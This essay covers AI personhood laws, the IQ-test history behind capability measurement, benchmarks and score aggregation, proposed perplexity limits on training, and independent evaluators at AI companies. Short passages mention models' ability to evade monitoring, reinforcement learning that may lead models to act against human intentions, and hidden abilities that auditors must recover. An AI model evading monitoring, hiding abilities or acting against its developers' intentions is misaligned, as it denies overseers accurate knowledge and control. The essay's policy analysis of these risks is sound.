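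The worry that defendants will shift blame onto AI systems is sound, but a legislature can address it directly. California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and it did so without deciding what an AI system is.

Critics object most strongly that these laws make no allowance for new evidence. Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, notes that none of the bills expires, provides for scientific review or distinguishes current systems from future ones. He suggests that a ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or that a report from the National Academies could require them to reconsider it. A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so he exaggerates when he writes that such laws close the question permanently. But somebody has to persuade it to act, and until then judges can't recognise an AI system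 as a legal person even if the evidence changes. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law for taking this power from the courts.

His objection is more damaging to Ohio's bill than to Tennessee's law. Tennessee made a policy decision to exclude AI from the word "person". Ohio's bill declares that AI systems are not conscious, but legislators can't make a factual claim true by voting for it, and the declaration does nothing more to stop companies from avoiding blame.

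### Intelligence, rank and disability

Such bans at least don't rank anyone by intelligence. Cave (2020) argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* that people have used claims about mental ability to justify hierarchies since ancient Greece. Aristotle thought that reason made some people natural rulers and that people without it were slaves by nature. European writers later defended colonial conquest on similar grounds, and American psychologists used IQ tests to defend their own social order. The link between intelligence and rank is not inevitable, because for much of the time between Aristotle and the colonial empires, Europeans valued piety more than intelligence and justified power by divine right or inheritance.

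This history is a good reason to be suspicious of a sliding scale that gives machines more standing as they become more capable, because people may accept the idea out of habit. It doesn't refute proposals for AI rights, and Cave says it doesn't discredit the whole science of intelligence testing. Cave's historical argument has less force against Salib and Goldstein, who would give AI agents property to control them.

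Ehrett (2026) gives a more specific warning in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, an American research organisation. He predicts that AI personhood would harden attitudes towards disabled people. Supporters of AI personhood often base their case on how well AI systems perform mental tasks. Ehrett argues that if the law accepted this reasoning, it would in effect treat personhood as coming from cognitive performance, and people who fell short of a rising standard would seem less than full persons. He expects more pressure to abort fetuses likely to have intellectual disabilities, and more euthanasia of people in mental decline.

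Ehrett has no direct evidence for this prediction, and the logic has a gap, because a rule that intelligence is enough for personhood doesn't imply that it is necessary. Corporate personhood, for example, hasn't obviously lowered anyone's opinion of people who lack financial skills. But people don't always keep the two claims separate. Joseph Fletcher went from listing the marks of humanity to denying that people with very low IQs were human. The warning is most convincing if a court or legislature gives an AI system rights explicitly because it is intelligent. It hardly applies if the rights are based on sentience, which severely disabled people share with everyone else.

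Ehrett also endorses the New York courts' reasoning about chimpanzees, which by itself would leave out people too disabled to bear duties.

### How AI systems differ from the people IQ tests excluded

Virginia took away Carrie Buck's ability to have children, whereas refusing an AI system personhood takes away no rights it already has. If the system feels nothing, the refusal doesn't harm it. But withholding rights can be wrong even when there are few to lose. Enslaved people had few legal rights, and keeping them in that position was a terrible wrong. Chesterman warns, however, that comparing AI systems to oppressed people can trivialise human rights and ignore the difference between feeling something and simulating it.

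Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, warns that a society may do grave wrong to AI systems if it denies them full rights they deserve, but may sacrifice people's interests for nothing if it grants those rights to systems that don't deserve them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suggest a way to reduce this conflict. They argue that American law could recognise some future AI systems as natural persons and still require a switch that suspends them and stores their state. Permanent deletion, which is irreversible as Buck's sterilisation was, would be harder to justify.

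AI systems can be copied, which creates a problem that IQ testers never faced. If one system qualified for the vote, its owner might create a million more voters by duplicating it. It is also unclear whether a court would consider the legal person to be the trained model, a copy running on a particular server, or the character that appears in one conversation.

Copying would also weaken liability, as Claudio Zucca argues in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Suppose a firm runs one AI company with $1 million in assets, enough to pay for $800,000 of damage. If the firm splits the work among 100 AI companies with $10,000 each, a victim of any one of them can recover only $10,000. If all 100 run on the same faulty model, they might cause $80 million of damage with $1 million between them. Zucca notes that under current rules the model's developer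 would bear only a small part of that loss.

AI developers also create the systems being assessed. Priddy could choose who tested Carrie Buck and what to tell the court, but he couldn't redesign her mind. An AI company can train a system to ask for rights or to say it wants none, whichever suits the company. This raises the question of whether outsiders can reliably measure the system's abilities. Ehrett adds that if AI systems became persons, their developers would probably speak for them in court and in politics. Unlike the colony that paid Buck's lawyer, an AI company would probably want the system it represented to succeed, especially if the system's new rights protected the company from lawsuits.

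## Can measurements of AI capability carry legal weight, and who controls them?

Most proposals to give AI systems rights according to their abilities have not become law. Laws that already use a capability metric (a number that summarises what a system can do, or a proxy for it) usually impose duties on the developer instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Californian law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

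Legislators chose the amount of computing used in training as a proxy for capability because developers can count it before anyone has tested the model. But this proxy can become less accurate over time. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world, and a cutoff at 10^26 would miss them. Testing capabilities directly would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose the tests.

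### What AI benchmarks share with IQ tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that people who design AI benchmarks make the same kinds of choices as people who design IQ tests. People use the word "intelligent", like "healthy", both to describe and to praise. Anyone who builds an intelligence test therefore has to decide which abilities are worth praising, and statistics can't settle that.

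Value judgments affect which tasks a benchmark includes. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, averaged scores on eight tasks that critics thought its designers had picked largely for convenience. HELM, a later benchmark, included the detection of toxic language, and its designers said their selection reflected a view of what matters to society. The publishers of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test made a similar choice when they removed differences between boys' and girls' scores but did not try to remove racial differences.

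Designers also choose what counts as evidence that a test is valid. AI researchers often test a model on examples held back from its training data, which reveals little about how it will perform elsewhere. To learn more, they have to pick an outcome that the score should predict. Defenders of IQ tests pointed to school grades, whereas Judge Peckham in California wanted proof that low scorers could not benefit from ordinary lessons. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that the standard of evidence should rise with the harm a mistake could do. A court may therefore need stronger evidence that a benchmark is valid than an advertisement comparing chatbots would.

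Their third concern is path dependence, in which early choices become hard to reverse. A child with a low IQ score might go to a class that taught less reading and then do worse on the next test. In AI, seven of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE's predecessor involved matching sequences of text, which suited transformers, the design behind today's language models. High scores attracted money and researchers to transformers, whose scores rose further. Nobody knows how well other designs would have done with the same investment.

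The comparison is most convincing for tasks and validity. Path dependence in AI may waste good ideas, but neglecting a type of software is less serious than neglecting a child. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li don't think measurement is hopeless. They want designers to state the values behind their choices and then let evidence alone decide the results. This would help people judge a benchmark, but its makers would still control those choices.

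A cutoff written into law would also go out of date. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 2020, was once the standard test of language models. The best score rose from 43.9% that year to 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A legal duty that began at 95% would never have applied to an honestly tested model.

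### A human ability test for machines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most mental tasks, but there is no agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy and guides the design of most modern IQ tests. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's leading developers, co-wrote the paper.

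"A Definition of AGI" divides intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and several kinds of memory, and gives each a weight of 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both.

Unlike an IQ, this score does not rank a system within a group, so it doesn't change when other systems improve. But 100% is hard to reach. The physics test, for instance, requires top grades in two advanced American school exams. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a full score describes someone who has mastered every area they test. Many educated adults would score lower, and a deaf professor would lose marks for hearing.

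*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with relying on a century of work on human tests and naming a precise comparison group. It also points out that the theory's independent origin doesn't extend to the choices made in applying it to AI, which include how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what counts as a pass. Those choices need to be disclosed. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

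A test may also not measure the same ability in a machine as in a person. A person who can answer questions about a long story a week later has probably formed a lasting memory. An AI system may answer them because its operator has put the whole story in its prompt again. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can hide a serious weakness. Developers can also train a model on questions very similar to those in the test, so evaluators should reword the test questions.

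### Is there a general factor in AI?

A single score is most useful when different abilities rise and fall together, as they tend to in people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI models. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one general factor accounted for 90% of the variation between models, compared with a typical 40 to 60% for human tests.

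Some of this came from progress over time, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. After he removed that trend, the factor still accounted for 77%. When he compared models from different periods on four of the benchmarks, the figure was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% for later models. The last group included models trained to reason at length before answering, which helps more with hard mathematics than with recalling facts.

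The decline is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The last group had only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. When he added the models one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in the calculation, the general factor stayed above 90%.

Even a strong factor wouldn't prove that the models share a single underlying ability. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) repeats an old criticism of human intelligence research, that this kind of statistical analysis can suggest a common cause without ruling out other causes. Scores could also rise together because AI models learn from much of the same text, or because their developers work towards the same benchmarks.

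A court or regulator would also need to know whether the score predicts anything that matters for the case. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of intelligence, with users' preferences and with results on practical tasks such as answering programming questions. The rankings often differed. Users' votes are a questionable standard too, since people may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Still, for a law meant to prevent cyberattacks, a test of hacking ability is more relevant than a puzzle test.

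Dhar and colleagues also point out that two systems with the same average may fail on different tasks, one only on the hardest and the other only on trivial ones.

### One system on both sides of a cutoff

Suppose an AI system scores 95 for programming, 90 for science and 20 for memory, and a law applies to systems that score at least 60 overall. Whether it applies depends on how the regulator combines the scores:

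| Formula | Result | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95 | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean: (95 + 90 + 20) / 3 | 68.3 | Yes |
| Geometric mean: cube root of 95 × 90 × 20 | 55.5 | No |
| Lowest score | 20 | No |

The arithmetic mean lets strong scores make up for a weak one. The geometric mean does so much less, and the lowest score doesn't do so at all. Most of these formulas belong to one family, which has an adjustable exponent *p*:

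average = ((95^p + 90^p + 20^p) / 3)^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* becomes very negative it approaches the lowest score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models across a range of exponents and uses the area under the resulting curve. It argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, so an average that hides a severe weakness is misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores for the same reason, because a system could score 90% on their scale while being unable to form any lasting memories.

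The best formula for a law, though, depends on the law's purpose. A company that claims its system matches an educated adult should have to show that the system has no severe weakness. For a duty to guard against dangerous uses, the regulator should look at the dangerous skill by itself, because a system that is excellent at writing malicious software may be dangerous even if its memory is poor.

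The formula also affects how a developer might cheat. If the example system's memory score fell from 20 to 0, its arithmetic mean would be 61.7, still above the cutoff, but its geometric mean would be zero. With a geometric mean, a developer could therefore escape the law by crippling only one ability. A developer that wanted to pass the cutoff could raise memory from 20 to 26, which would lift the geometric mean to 60.6.

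All these averages assume that ten points mean the same on every test. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can usually show which model is better but not by how much. A small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any. Binet had a similar reservation about his own scale in 1905.

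### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no exam questions. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. For example, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

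*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression of text, which perplexity measures. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, although he doesn't know what they will be and developers may not be testing for them.

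He published OpenAI's own figures to start the process. He admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and said that loss is excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But he gave three reasons why loss makes a poor limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, sets them out with his figures.

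Loss does not reflect the capability a model gains in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a wider gap between GPT-4o and o3, which scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

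Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He fears that limiting the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

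Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a simple example of how a developer could evade a limit on perplexity: build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or retrain the model to recover abilities its developer had hidden.

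For years AI companies have wanted high benchmark scores to show customers. If the law set a limit on measured capability, they would have a reason to want low scores, like a defendant in a death penalty case whose life may depend on a low IQ score.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67. If a rule required companies to stop when loss per token fell below 0.7, only the second would have to stop. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes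 of the two published curves but not their heights.

This problem looks fixable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts for every company, and the loss could be calculated per character instead of per token. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and then make very fast progress if it was lifted or somebody broke it.

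They still support the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits. Pachocki himself listed advances outside the first stage of training among the proposal's weaknesses and asked for other measurements too, so he and Kaplan disagree less than they appear to. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against relying on loss alone, but they don't show that a limit on loss would be useless alongside others.

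Larsen and colleagues make their support conditional on a reasonable third party judging whether companies have complied. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who that third party would be.

### When a contract depended on AGI

Commercial interests can shape such a judgement, as the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI shows. Microsoft invested in OpenAI on terms that would have ended some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes leaked documents according to which the two companies had also agreed on a financial test of $100 billion in profits. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe of the iPhone.

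Under terms announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which could no longer decide alone. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so Microsoft stood to gain from a late verdict and OpenAI from an early one. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do, even when the technology hasn't changed. Elon Musk, whose interest was the opposite of Microsoft's, claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already reached a form of AGI.

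OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, so they no longer depend on a finding of AGI, which is much easier to dispute than a fixed date. Two companies can agree to replace a bad criterion, but a person or an AI system whose rights depended on one would have to persuade a legislature or a court to change it.

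### Who lets the evaluators in?

The boards that ordered sterilisations relied on test results from institutions that wanted the operations. AI evaluators are in a somewhat similar position, because they usually need the developer's permission to see the most important evidence.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits what they can see, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't end their access. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably withdraw its invitation.

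OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. With four assessors, one friendly organisation is less likely to shape the public's view of the company, though an agreed scope can keep all of them away from an awkward subject. METR now works inside both companies, which should help it compare them, but its mistakes or loyalties could also affect what the public learns about both.

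The arrangement with the White House covers more companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will choose and pay their auditors, as they do for their accounts, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to offend it. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check.

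It is less clear whether Anthropic and OpenAI pay the evaluators who work inside them. A nonprofit such as METR can run on donations, while a commercial startup such as Goodfire needs customers. But even an evaluator the company does not pay depends on it for access, and may hesitate to publish something that could end that access.

METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In November 2026 it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgement on what it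 expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, so METR's criticism may not have been the reason.

METR's willingness to publish these findings is better evidence of independence than a contractual promise, although it is only one case. Outsiders still can't check the findings properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for people who think AI is already advancing too quickly. But the company with the most to lose from the evidence also decided how much of it the public could see. A government examiner bound to secrecy could read the full version and say whether the redactions were justified.

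Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed writing some of these arrangements into law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles, which include testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with access similar to employees'. A legal requirement would make it harder for a company to shut out an evaluator after a bad report. How much harder it became would depend on whether the company or a public body chose the replacement.
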